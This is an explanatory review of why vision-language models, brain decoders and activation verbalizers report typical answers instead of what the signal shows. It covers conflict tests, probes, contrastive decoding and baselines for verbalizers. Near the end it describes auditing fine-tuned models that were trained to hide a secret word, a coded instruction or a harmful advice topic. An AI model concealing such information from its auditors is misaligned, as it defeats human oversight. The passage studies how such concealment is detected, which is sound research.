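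| | Ordinary pictures | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority of 25) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | not listed here | 64.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on ordinary pictures but did worse than Gemma-4-31B, an open model, on edited ones. Across all models, 77% of the wrong answers on edited pictures gave the usual count. The share was about 74% when the models completed a sentence instead of choosing from a list, so the listed options did not cause the pattern.

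Missing parts were harder than extra ones. Models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, and for 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Perhaps an extra leg attracts more attention than a gap.

Chen and colleagues tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on CDH-Bench and also found that strong models frequently reverted to the usual answer. The CounterCount scores may understate what the best systems can now do, because the models ran without extended reasoning and stronger ones have appeared since.

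### Zooming, tools, reasoning and examples

If a model misses the extra leg because the leg is small, a closer view should help. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a crop or an enlargement of the edited region. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead put solved examples in the prompt, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5". The table lists the effects of these and other kinds of help. The tests differ, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

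| Help | Models | Change on edited pictures, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that some pictures are altered | 16 models | +4.3 | Alzahrani and colleagues |
| Extended reasoning | 4 open models | +3.8 | Alzahrani and colleagues |
| Image tools, used when the model chooses | o4-mini | +1.9 | Vo and colleagues |
| Better of crop and enlargement | Claude Sonnet 4 | +11.8 | Sun and colleagues |
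| Better of crop and enlargement | GPT-5 | +4.5 | Sun and colleagues |
| Better of crop and enlargement | 6 open models | −5.7 to +0.5 | Sun and colleagues |
| Background removed | 5 models | +21.1 | Vo and colleagues |
| 16 solved examples | Qwen3-VL-235B | +27.2 | Wang and colleagues |

Close-ups helped the two proprietary models but not the open ones, and they did not help with counting. Sun and colleagues chose the region shown in each close-up, so a model that has to find the region itself may gain less. When o4-mini could use tools, it used them for only 30% of the questions.

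Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned longer, then fell. Models may reason longest about the hardest questions, so the decline does not prove that extra reasoning lowers accuracy.

The gain from removing the background suggests that recognizing a familiar subject triggers the usual answer. Alzahrani and colleagues also found support for this: blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Replacing a word such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were recognizing the subject from the picture.

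Solved examples produced the largest gain, and accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed (+2.9 points). The examples included both ordinary and edited pictures where possible, so the model could not succeed by always choosing an unusual answer. In leg counting, however, accuracy rose by 29 points on edited animals but fell by 6 on ordinary ones, so some of that gain may reflect a weaker expectation of the usual count instead of better counting.

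Examples do not help every model. Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and o4-mini labeled examples of one normal animal and one with an extra leg. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 16 points, but o4-mini's rose by less than 2. Some of o4-mini's replies included doubts about whether the labels were correct.

### Building a fair conflict test

The unusual feature has to be easy to see. In tests by Vo and colleagues, models scored 18% on altered shoe logos but 0.4% on car logos, which take up much less of the picture. Some of the car errors may therefore be misperceptions. Large counts cause a similar problem. In CounterCount, accuracy on edited pictures fell from 69% for two parts to 20% for seven or more.

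People should also be able to answer the test questions correctly. Wang and colleagues had two people label each picture without knowing the intended answer, and kept the picture only if both chose that answer. This check catches mistakes by image generators, which also have priors. When Vo and colleagues requested an Audi logo with five rings, the generator often drew the usual four.

Each pair should differ in one fact, and the question should stay the same. Chen and colleagues, for example, ask "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" about both the ordinary and the altered chicken. Sun and colleagues applied the same principle to brain scans by copying the tumour region from one kind of MRI image into another kind from the same patient. The anatomy stayed the same, but the tumour no longer matched the surrounding tissue. No scanner would produce such an image, so the test measures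 whether a model notices the mismatch, not whether it can diagnose a tumour.

Unedited pictures show whether the model can interpret the question and has learned about the subject. They should come from the same generator as the edited ones, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, because otherwise a difference in image quality could affect the scores.

But a model can pass the unedited control from memory, so evaluators also need a task with no usual answer. Vo and colleagues tested a small version of LLaVA-OneVision on animals with four or five legs, and it scored 50%, the same as guessing. It scored only 66% when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five. This model's failure is therefore probably due in large part to poor counting, not just to the prior.

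### Is it unfair to test with five-legged dogs?

A system that expects dogs to have four legs is using accurate knowledge. Weak evidence should not overturn that expectation, just as it should not be enough to report a rare finding in a scan. If a photograph is blurred and a tail could pass for a leg, the system should report four legs. But it should report five when a sharp picture shows five separate legs.

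CounterCount warned models that some pictures had been altered. If models failed only because they reasonably expected unaltered pictures, the warning should have removed most of their errors, but their average accuracy rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%. People scored about 98% with or without the warning. However, the large gains from solved examples suggest that some models can adjust their expectations when the prompt gives them enough reason to.

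Editing may also leave visual flaws that confuse a model. Such flaws cannot explain all the failures, because Vo and colleagues drew their flags with code and the models still scored only 9% on them. Researchers testing verbalizers can avoid image flaws by using unusual text, such as invented biographies with shuffled attributes.

A conflict test contains far more atypical cases than everyday use, so its error rate does not estimate how often a describer will be wrong in practice. The invented describer gets 85% of five-legged dogs wrong, but if only one picture in 100 shows such a dog, these errors affect less than 1% of its descriptions. That may be acceptable for captions of holiday photographs, but in radiology the unusual scans are often the ones for which an accurate report matters most.

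## Finding the stage at which the signal is lost, and the remedy that fits

A conflict test can show that a describer answered "four" for a five-legged dog, but not why. The extra leg may be too blurred in the image to count. The encoder may have dropped it. Or the language model that writes the text (the writer) may have received it and produced the usual number anyway. Each fault needs a different repair, so it makes sense to check the stages in the order the signal passes through them.

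| Stage | Test | Sign that the fault is here | Possible repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Ask a person or a separate classifier for the fact | Neither can recover it | Better sensor, extra inputs, abstention |
| Encoder | Train a small classifier on the encoding | The fact is in the signal, but the classifier fails | Better encoder |
| Writer | Compare that classifier with the description | The classifier succeeds and the description is wrong | Retraining, preference training, contrastive decoding |

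### Is the fact in the signal?

The person or classifier must get exactly what the describer gets. If the describer works from a shrunken copy of an X-ray, a radiologist reading the full-size original is doing an easier task. The test should also include cases where the usual answer is wrong, because people also guess the usual answer.

Checking whether a brain recording contains the relevant information requires a classifier. A successful classifier shows that the information is there, but a failed one is inconclusive because a better classifier might succeed. The EEG models that matched recordings to sentence vectors passed this test, although their generated text hardly improved.

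A single scan cannot show some facts, such as whether a finding is "unchanged". The remedy is to supply the earlier scan or remove such comparisons from the training reports.

Evaluators can also destroy the information on purpose. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in photographs and added noise to those objects. Raising the noise from 0% to 90% raised the error rate from 39.2% to 74.7%, as expected if the answers depend on the object. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gradually blurred the images of twelve benchmarks. Many answers from the three models it tested were still scored as correct at the strongest blur. Those answers did not come from the fine detail that blurring removes, but they may have come from the coarse shapes it leaves intact.

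### Does the encoder keep it?

The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict one fact from the encoder's output while the encoder stays fixed. If a probe can distinguish four legs from five in pictures it wasn't trained on, the encoding contains the number of legs.

A probe can also succeed by guessing. It may predict "yellow" because it detects a banana rather than the color, so its test set also needs blue bananas.

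A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, as *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out. Many probes average the vectors for all parts of the image. If one picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and another shows a blue square and a red circle, both averages may contain the same two colors and the same two shapes. The probe then cannot recover which color belongs to which shape, even if the separate vectors clearly encode it. Evaluators should try a second kind of probe before they replace the encoder.

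Sometimes the encoder is at fault. The same paper cites experiments that trace some spatial errors to the way CLIP-style encoders learn, and to the flattening of the image into a one-dimensional sequence. Using other encoders and adding two-dimensional position information improved spatial reasoning in versions of LLaVA but did not fix it. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* examines "concept vectors", directions in a model's internal numbers that stand for things such as a color. Models made certain errors more often when these vectors overlapped more. The overlap may not cause the errors, but a language model will have trouble distinguishing two things that are represented almost identically in its input.

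Information can also be lost between the encoder and the language model, so *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) uses separate probes for the encoder, the image part of the language model's input and the text part. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses similar probes to find the positions of data points in charts. The encoder probe was 100% accurate for all three models tested, so only the probes inside the language model showed differences between them. Accuracy there stayed fairly high for InternVL3 and dropped sharply for LLaVA-OneVision. For LLaMA-3.2 it rose from layer to layer but never reached the encoder's level.

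### Does the writer use it?

A readout gap occurs when information is present in the signal or its encoding but missing from the description. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured this gap in vision-language models.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared encoders with complete models built on the same, unchanged encoders. In one task, a picture has a dot on it and the model must find the matching dot among four in a second picture. The encoder "answers" when the researchers pick the dot whose vector is most similar. The complete model gets the same pictures and a multiple-choice question. These are the results for an encoder called DINOv2:

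| Task | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match points despite new light or viewpoint | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Match art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

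In four of the six tasks, the complete model did little or no better with the pictures than with a blank image. Yet the information needed for the tasks had generally reached the language model, because the tasks could still be solved using the image vectors inside it.

The comparison favors the encoder, because the researchers chose a suitable readout for each task, whereas the model had to work out the task from a question. But tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples per task improved performance only slightly. The researchers then fine-tuned the encoder, the connecting layer or the language model on 5,000 examples, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Tuning the language model produced the largest improvement in most tasks.

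Veikherman and colleagues estimated how many ordinary errors arise this way. Their probe takes the internal vectors for the part of the picture that contains the object and converts each one into a ranking of the vocabulary. If a traffic light is red, "red" should rank above the other colors. The picture comes before the question in the model's input, so these vectors cannot contain information from the question. A second probe checks whether the object is represented. Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

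Because the probe makes mistakes, the researchers also calculated a lower bound on the share of errors in which the evidence was present. They assumed that when evidence is absent, the probe detects nothing at least as often as it does after they add moderate noise to the object. For LLaVA, it detected nothing in 15.6% of the original errors and in roughly 69% of the noisy versions (a figure implied by the published bound). Under that assumption, evidence was absent in at most about 22.5% of the errors (15.6 ÷ 69) and present in at least 77.5%. The lower bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

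These figures probably include some errors in which the model looked in the wrong place, because the researchers told the probe where the object was but the model had to find it. When they increased the model's attention to the right region, it corrected 25.2% of the errors for which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, although about three quarters of the supposedly repairable answers stayed wrong.

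*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports an even larger gap, but its measure exaggerates the problem. On 83 pictures, probes distinguished altered from unaltered versions 72% to 79% of the time, while the alterations changed at most about 13% of the six models' answers. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first to get a gap of 66 to 71 points. But random guessing would score 50% on the probes' task, and the 83 pictures were ones where alterations had barely changed Qwen3-VL's answers. Detecting that a picture has been altered is also easier than extracting the answer to a question about it.

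Other experiments suggest that the prior overrides the visual signal late in the model. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compares models' internal states for ordinary pictures and altered ones, such as a blue banana. The states differed in every model, but the size of the difference barely predicted which answers would be right (an AUC of 0.528, where 0.5 is chance). Models were usually right when the visual answer clearly led at the final layer. Zhou and colleagues could read the correct answer from middle layers, but it had little effect on the output until the last ones. They could change the answer by swapping internal states between examples, but only in late layers.

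All these studies used models whose internal activations researchers can inspect, and many of the models were small, so the figures may not hold for the leading proprietary systems.

### Why writers neglect signals

Next-word training rewards a describer for using the signal only to the extent that this improves its predictions. If a finding is present in 5% of scans, a describer that knows this rate but ignores the scan adds, on average, only 0.29 bits per report to its training loss. Guessing between two equally common words adds a full bit. Ordinary phrasing therefore dominates the training score, even though the finding may be the only part of the report that matters to the patient.

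A strong text decoder can ignore the encoded signal altogether. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) found this in a variational autoencoder, in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. An encoder turns a sentence into a code, and a decoder tries to reproduce the sentence from the code and the preceding words. Training penalizes the information in the code through a term called the KL divergence. In nearly every ordinary training run, this term fell to zero because the code had become random noise with the same distribution for every sentence. The decoder had learned to predict each word from the words before it, and once it ignored the code, the encoder received almost no training signal that could have made the code useful. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

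Bowman and colleagues got the decoder to use the code by gradually phasing in the penalty for using it and by hiding some of the preceding words. Even then, the code accounted for only 2 of a total loss of 101, slightly worse than a plain language model's 100. The code became valuable when they hid all the preceding words, which left the decoder little else to go on. Its share rose to 15 of a total of 125, while the plain model's loss rose to 135.

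Most describers are not explicitly penalized for using the signal, so they are less likely to ignore it completely. They can still learn the easy word patterns first, as Rohrbach and colleagues saw in captioners, after which a difficult signal does little to improve their predictions. Hiding words was not enough to make the recordings useful to the fMRI decoder of Suvakovic and colleagues, so that remedy also has limits.

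Collapse is easy to spot because a collapsed model writes nearly the same sentence whatever code it receives, as *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) shows. A describer that gives similar reports for very different signals may have collapsed too.

Systems that describe images also learn from their training data which objects tend to occur together. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added noise to photographs and found that models then invented more objects that are common in the training data or that often accompany the ones in the picture. When noise was added to a picture of a black banana, the model became less likely to call it "black" and more likely to call it "yellow" or "green".

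A model can also depend less on the image as its text grows. In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) compared LLaVA's next-word probabilities with and without the image. The two sets became more alike as the captions got longer, while the number of hallucinated objects rose.

Some of this convergence is harmless. After "peanut bu", both versions predict the rest of "butter", and the rest of a caption depends less on the picture once everything important has been mentioned. The order of description also matters. When Chen and colleagues asked for the least obvious objects first, hallucinations moved towards the start. Fading use of the image therefore only partly explains why objects mentioned late are so often wrong.

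### Better encoders

A finer encoding can reduce hallucination when the encoder is at fault. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* compares two encoders of almost the same size, one that divides the picture into patches 32 pixels wide and one that uses 16-pixel patches. With the smaller patches, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 17.9% to 14.7%. A larger encoder with 14-pixel patches lowered it to 11.6%. Using a finer encoding need not remove true details from the captions, and caption quality also improved.

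Improving the encoder achieves little if the fault lies in the language model that writes the answer. In Fu and colleagues' point-matching task, DINOv2 scored 81.9% on its own and CLIP scored 53.2%. The complete models built on them scored 17.0% and 18.1%, so the much better encoder made no useful difference.

### Training on unlikely combinations

Another remedy is to change the object combinations a captioner learns from. In *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2022) gave captioners a list of detected objects along with the usual visual features. They then trained the captioners further, often replacing an object in both the list and the caption, so that "a man is holding a bat" became "a toothbrush is holding a bat". The captioners could no longer rely on which objects usually appear together and had to use the list.

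| Share of captions with a hallucinated object | UpDown captioner | AoA captioner |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| With object list | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| With object list and altered captions | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| The same, with a perfect object list in the test | 3.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the object list, which gave the writer clearer evidence. The altered captions added 0.5 and 0.9 points. The last row shows that mistakes by the object detector caused about half of the remaining hallucinations, and retraining the writer cannot fix those.

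The researchers did not measure how many real objects the captions left out. Some loss of detail is likely because they removed adjectives from the altered captions, since "small black" might make sense for a cat but not for the toothbrush that replaced it. A model trained on captions in which toothbrushes hold bats also has a less accurate prior, which may lead to more errors when the image is too blurred to show what is there.

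### Visual contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding leaves the model as it is and changes how it chooses words. In the version by Leng and colleagues, the model scores each possible next word twice, once with the real image and once with a copy distorted by noise. The scores are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. The rule combines them:

new score = (1 + a) × logit with the image − a × logit with the distorted image

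Leng and colleagues set a to 1. Suppose a picture shows a dog, and the model has to choose between "clock" and "dog":

| Word | With the image | With the distorted image | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| clock | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.2 = 1.8 |
| dog | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 2.8 |

If these are the only two words, ordinary decoding gives "clock" a probability of 62%. The image had raised the score of "dog" by 1.3 and lowered that of "clock" by 0.2. The correction counts these changes twice, which gives "dog" a probability of 73%.

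This is a form of dividing by the prior, using the distorted image to estimate it. Setting a to 1 ranks words in the same order as dividing by the square root of that estimate, which is one of the intermediate settings that Lin and colleagues recommend.

The rule can also remove correct words. If a pizza is on a table, "table" might score 3.0 with the image and 2.8 without it, for an adjusted score of 3.2. "Lamp", for a lamp at the edge of the picture, might score 2.0 and 0.5, for an adjusted score of 3.5. The caption would then mention the lamp first and might omit the table.

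To stop the rule from promoting absurd words, Leng and colleagues considered only words whose original probability was at least a tenth of the most likely word's. With this constraint, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the random version of POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, rose from 83.3% to 87.7%. The gain on the adversarial version was smaller, from 79.0% to 80.9%.

### Where the reported gains came from

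Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that such gains have little to do with hallucination. When they asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about distorted images, it mostly answered "no", presumably because it could detect little in them. Subtracting the scores for distorted images therefore pushes the model towards "yes". In the random version of the questions on MSCOCO photographs, the model originally answered "yes" only 39% of the time, although "yes" was correct for half of the questions. Almost any push towards "yes" would therefore help.

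They tested this with two sham methods. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. In the table, the shares of "yes" answers for present and absent objects are calculated from the published accuracy and overall share of "yes".

| Method | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects, random | "Yes" to absent objects, adversarial | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, adversarial |
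|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 76% | 2% | 9% | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| Contrastive decoding | 85% | 8% | 21% | 88.6% | 81.9% |
| Sham: added instruction | 78% | 3% | 10% | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 84% | 5% | 17% | 89.6% | 83.6% |

Contrastive decoding helped the model find more of the objects that were present, but it also made the model report more absent ones, more than twice as many in the adversarial version. That is a failure for a method meant to reduce hallucination, and its higher accuracy on the random version hides it. Changing close calls to "yes" worked better than contrastive decoding in both versions.

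The other source of the gains is the removal of errors caused by random picking. Leng and colleagues had both the original and the corrected versions of the models pick words at random according to their probabilities. Yin and colleagues give the example of a question to which LLaVA assigns 91.2% to "no", the correct answer, and 8.8% to "yes", so random picking is wrong 8.8% of the time. The one-tenth constraint removes "yes", because 8.8% is just below a tenth of 91.2%, and the model then always answers correctly. On the GQA photographs, the constraint alone produced about three quarters of contrastive decoding's average gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Always choosing the most likely answer would remove the same errors without any contrast.

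The criticism is convincing for LLaVA-1.5, but it doesn't explain every result. Leng and colleagues reported that contrastive decoding reduced InstructBLIP's false "yes" answers without reducing its correct ones. Yin and colleagues did not test that model. Pushing a model towards "yes" cannot produce this result, though choosing answers less randomly might explain part of it.

The evidence from captions is also mixed. Yin and colleagues found that contrastive decoding with a distorted image raised the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained a hallucinated object from 21.6% to 25.4%. Favero and colleagues tested an older LLaVA with a contrastive method that removes the image instead of distorting it. The share fell from 17.5% to 14.8%, and the captions mentioned slightly more of the real objects. The model's output without an image may simply be a better estimate of the language prior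 than its output with a distorted one.

*Mask What Matters* (2026) describes another alternative, which removes only the main objects from the second image. In principle, this should avoid a general push towards "yes", because the two images would give similar scores for an object that is in neither.

Researchers still often test these methods in ways that do not answer the objections. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) again compares methods on POPE with randomly picked words. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) improves on this by reporting how far the share of "yes" answers is from the correct share. A model that answered at random would also have a balanced share, so readers need separate error rates for present and absent objects.

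### The cost in true details

Favero and colleagues measured what their correction left out. Their method, M3ID, contrasts the model with and without the image and strengthens the correction as the caption grows, to counter the fading use of the image. For the word at position t, it replaces a in the contrastive rule with

a = e^(λt) − 1

where λ sets how fast the correction grows. It skips the correction when the model is already confident of the next word, which protects words such as "butter" after "peanut". The last column of the table is the share of annotated objects that the captions of LLaVA-7B mentioned.

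| λ | a at position 50 | Hallucinated share of object mentions | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 8.0% | 53.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 7.3% | 53.7% |
| 0.02 | 1.7 | 5.8% | 55.0% |
| 0.03 | 3.5 | 6.2% | 52.0% |
| 0.1 | 147 | 7.2% | 45.5% |

A moderate correction reduced hallucinations without losing real objects. The strongest correction left out about one in seven of the real objects in the uncorrected captions, and it reduced hallucinations hardly any further. It tends to drop true details that are easy to guess. For example, in a picture of a man with a dog on a leash, the corrected caption may leave out the man because the leash already implies a person.

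Preference training can build a similar correction into the model. Favero and colleagues used direct preference optimization, the method that Banerjee and colleagues used to reduce invented references to earlier scans. M3ID generated the preferred captions. For the rejected captions, the model wrote the first sentence with the picture and the rest without it. The 10,000 pairs needed no human labels. The table shows the results for LLaVA-13B. Those for yes/no questions were again calculated from the published figures for the random version of POPE.

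| | Captions with a hallucinated object | Real objects mentioned | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.5% | 55.2% | 98.5% | 62.7% |
| M3ID | 13.2% | 54.0% | 89.9% | 21.3% |
| M3ID and preference training | 12.6% | 54.2% | 88.6% | 18.2% |

The captions lost very little. After preference training, the model missed about one in nine of the objects that were present in the yes/no test, compared with one in 67 before, but it reported far fewer absent ones. This older model had said "yes" too often, so shifting it towards "no" helped, as shifting LLaVA-1.5 towards "yes" did. Here too, some of the improvement may come from a better balance of answers.

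Methods that direct the writer to the right part of the image may avoid this trade-off. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, use attention in a model's deep layers to find the relevant regions, then highlight those regions by masking parts of the image. This improved accuracy in several model families without training. But it can only help if the encoding contains the evidence and the model's attention finds it.

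### Leaving a claim out

If the signal lacks the information, no change to the encoder or writer will supply it, and the describer should omit the claim or mark it as uncertain. Biten and colleagues cite research showing that visually impaired people prefer correct captions to complete ones.

When a describer drops its least confident claims, the number of true claims lost depends on how well its confidence separates true claims from false ones. Suppose it makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and drops the 30 in which it has least confidence. If 12 of those are false, the error rate falls from 20% to 11% (8 of 70), but 18 true claims are lost. That may be acceptable for a holiday photograph. In a radiology report, one of the 18 could be the early tumor, so it is safer to write "possible mass, not certain from this image" than to omit the finding.

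Confidence is also a poor guide when it comes from the prior. A describer can assign high confidence to a dog having four legs without counting them. It should compare its confidence with and without the signal before choosing what to leave out.

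## Testing verbalizers that answer questions about activations

Besides the baselines used for captioners and brain decoders, an activation verbalizer needs one that reads the model's input text. A language model computes its activations from that text, and people who study the model usually have it. A verbalizer can therefore rely entirely on the activations and still report only what a reader could have learned from the text.

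Two comparisons separate these cases. A no-activation baseline, which is a signal-free baseline for verbalizers, asks the verbalizer the same question without the activations. A text-only baseline gives an ordinary language model the target model's input text and asks it the same question. A verbalizer has to beat both baselines before its answers count as evidence of privileged information, meaning information about the target model that the input text alone would not give.

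### Putting an activation into a prompt

The method in *Activation Oracles* has four steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and record its activations at one layer, one vector per token.
2. Write a prompt for the verbalizer that contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question. An example is "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the verbalizer on this prompt. After its second layer, add each recorded activation to the vector that the verbalizer has computed for the matching placeholder.
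4. Let the remaining layers run and the verbalizer write its answer.

The verbalizer is a fine-tuned copy of the target, so a vector from one fits into the other. Step 3 also rescales the activation:

new vector = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's vector, v is the recorded activation, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20). The rule keeps the direction of v but replaces its length with that of h, so v becomes (0, 5). Adding this to h gives (3, 9).

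In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raised a verbalizer's score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85% by strengthening the inserted vector. They suggest that language models tend to weight all tokens about equally, so the other tokens can easily outweigh a single inserted vector.

Earlier methods insert activations in a similar way but differ in training and prompts:

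| Method | Training of the verbalizer | Activations inserted | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes (2024) | None | Usually one token's | A question or unfinished sentence, chosen for the task |
| SelfIE (2024) | None | One token's | A request to interpret the activation |
| LatentQA (2024) | Questions about a model's system prompt | All tokens' at one layer | A question |
| Activation Oracles (2025) | 64,000 system-prompt questions, 336,000 yes/no questions about texts, 600,000 context predictions | One or many tokens', from three depths | Any question |

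A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, for example to talk like a pirate. In context prediction, the oracle writes the words that came just before or after the recorded activations. This task makes up 60% of its training, so the oracle gets a lot of practice at text inversion (recovering the target's input text from the target's activations).

Verbalizers get specific content from activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a system that uses a small trained network to translate a target model's activations for a second model, the writer. Without activations, the fine-tuned writer still did fairly well on classification questions, because training had taught it the task and the typical answers, but it was much weaker on individual facts and summaries. All those facts were in the target's input text, so the result doesn't show whether verbalizers can get privileged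 information from activations.

### Secrets that the input text does not contain

Researchers can rule out the input text as the source of a verbalizer's answer by fine-tuning the target model to store new information in its weights. *Activation Oracles* trained its oracles only on the original models' activations, then used them, without further training, on versions of those models that had learned a secret. The secret was in neither the input nor the oracle's own weights.

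In one test, twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever stating it. The researchers told each version to reveal its word, recorded the activations for that prompt and asked the oracle what the word was. The table compares the oracle with the best earlier methods that use a model's internals.

| Hidden information | Oracle | Best earlier method using internals |
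|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% |
| Secret instruction, written in code | 59% | 52% |
| Topic of harmful fine-tuning | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

The coded instruction is weaker evidence than the secret word because it was in the target's prompt in base64, a standard text encoding. A language model that can decode base64 might find it without using any activations.

For the last row, the researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. Both models had received the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. From the difference alone, the oracle identified one target model as having learned to give risky financial advice. A score of 2 means an auditor using the oracle's descriptions identified the topic of the advice but missed that it was harmful.

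These results are good evidence that oracles can convey privileged information, but activations are not always the best source. On one of three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than the strongest method without access to internals, which was to have the target model continue a sentence such as "The secret is".

### Tests that a reader of the input can pass

Many earlier tests of verbalizers had no such safeguard. Li and colleagues re-examined six sets of questions used to evaluate Patchscopes and LatentQA. In a typical case, the target reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency.

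For the text-only baseline, the researchers gave an untrained copy of the verbalizer the input text and the question. They also trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, then gave its reconstructions to an ordinary model that answered the questions. The table shows average accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. The averages in the last four rows are calculated from the published scores for each set.

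| Method | What it received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Input text | 64% |
| LatentQA-trained verbalizer | All activations at one layer | 64% |
| Text inversion, then ordinary model | All activations at one layer | 64% |
| Patchscopes, any output correct | One activation | 38% |
| Text inversion, then ordinary model | One activation | 31% |
| Patchscopes, single output | One activation | 10% |

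With Ministral-8B, the ordinary model scored 68%, the LatentQA-trained verbalizer 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

The usual Patchscopes score is generous because the method inserts the activation into each of the verbalizer's layers in turn and counts as correct if any output contains the answer. With only one output, Patchscopes did worse than text inversion on five of the six sets and about the same on the sixth (6% against 5%).

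The experiment shows that a verbalizer would get the same score if it reconstructed the input and then answered from it, but does not prove that verbalizers do this. A good result on these questions therefore means that the activations preserve the input text and that the verbalizer has the relevant general knowledge, but it does not show whether the target model had worked out the answer.

### Invented people

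Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of invented people with six attributes each, to test whether a verbalizer reports the target model's knowledge or its own. They fine-tuned target models on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The verbalizer had not seen these texts, so it could only get the facts from the target's activations or guess them from the person's name.

There were three versions. In the first, the attributes fitted the names, so a person with a typically Italian name might come from Italy. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, both the people and the attributes were fictional. The table shows how often the LatentQA-trained verbalizer was right.

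| Attribute | Fits the name | Shuffled | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 0% |
| Music genre | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 0% |
| Food | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The shuffled version is a conflict test, because the answer the name suggests is usually wrong. For these targets, the verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the targets had learned. The verbalizer had evidently recovered the name from the activations and guessed the attributes.

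The zeros in the last column are harder to interpret. To answer correctly, the verbalizer would have had to write invented names of countries and dishes it had never encountered, and it might fail at that even if it used the activations well. The facts may also have been hard to find in the activations. In a larger fictional set, a probe trained on the activations averaged only 25%, while guessing would score about 10% or more because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

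The reverse test, in which Li and colleagues taught the fictional facts to the verbalizer, gives clearer evidence. The target was an ordinary Llama model that had never learned them, so a verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge would have done no better than guessing. The LatentQA-trained verbalizer averaged 27% over the six attributes and Patchscopes 37%. When the target had learned the facts too, they scored 24% and 35%. The two tests may not have covered the same people, but the target's knowledge made no visible difference. Someone using such a verbalizer to find out what the target knew would have wrongly concluded that the target knew facts only the verbalizer had learned.

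### Identical words, different internal states

Another way to exclude the input text is to keep the words at the recorded positions the same and change the text before them. Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, did this in 2026 with the published oracles for Qwen3, a family of open models.

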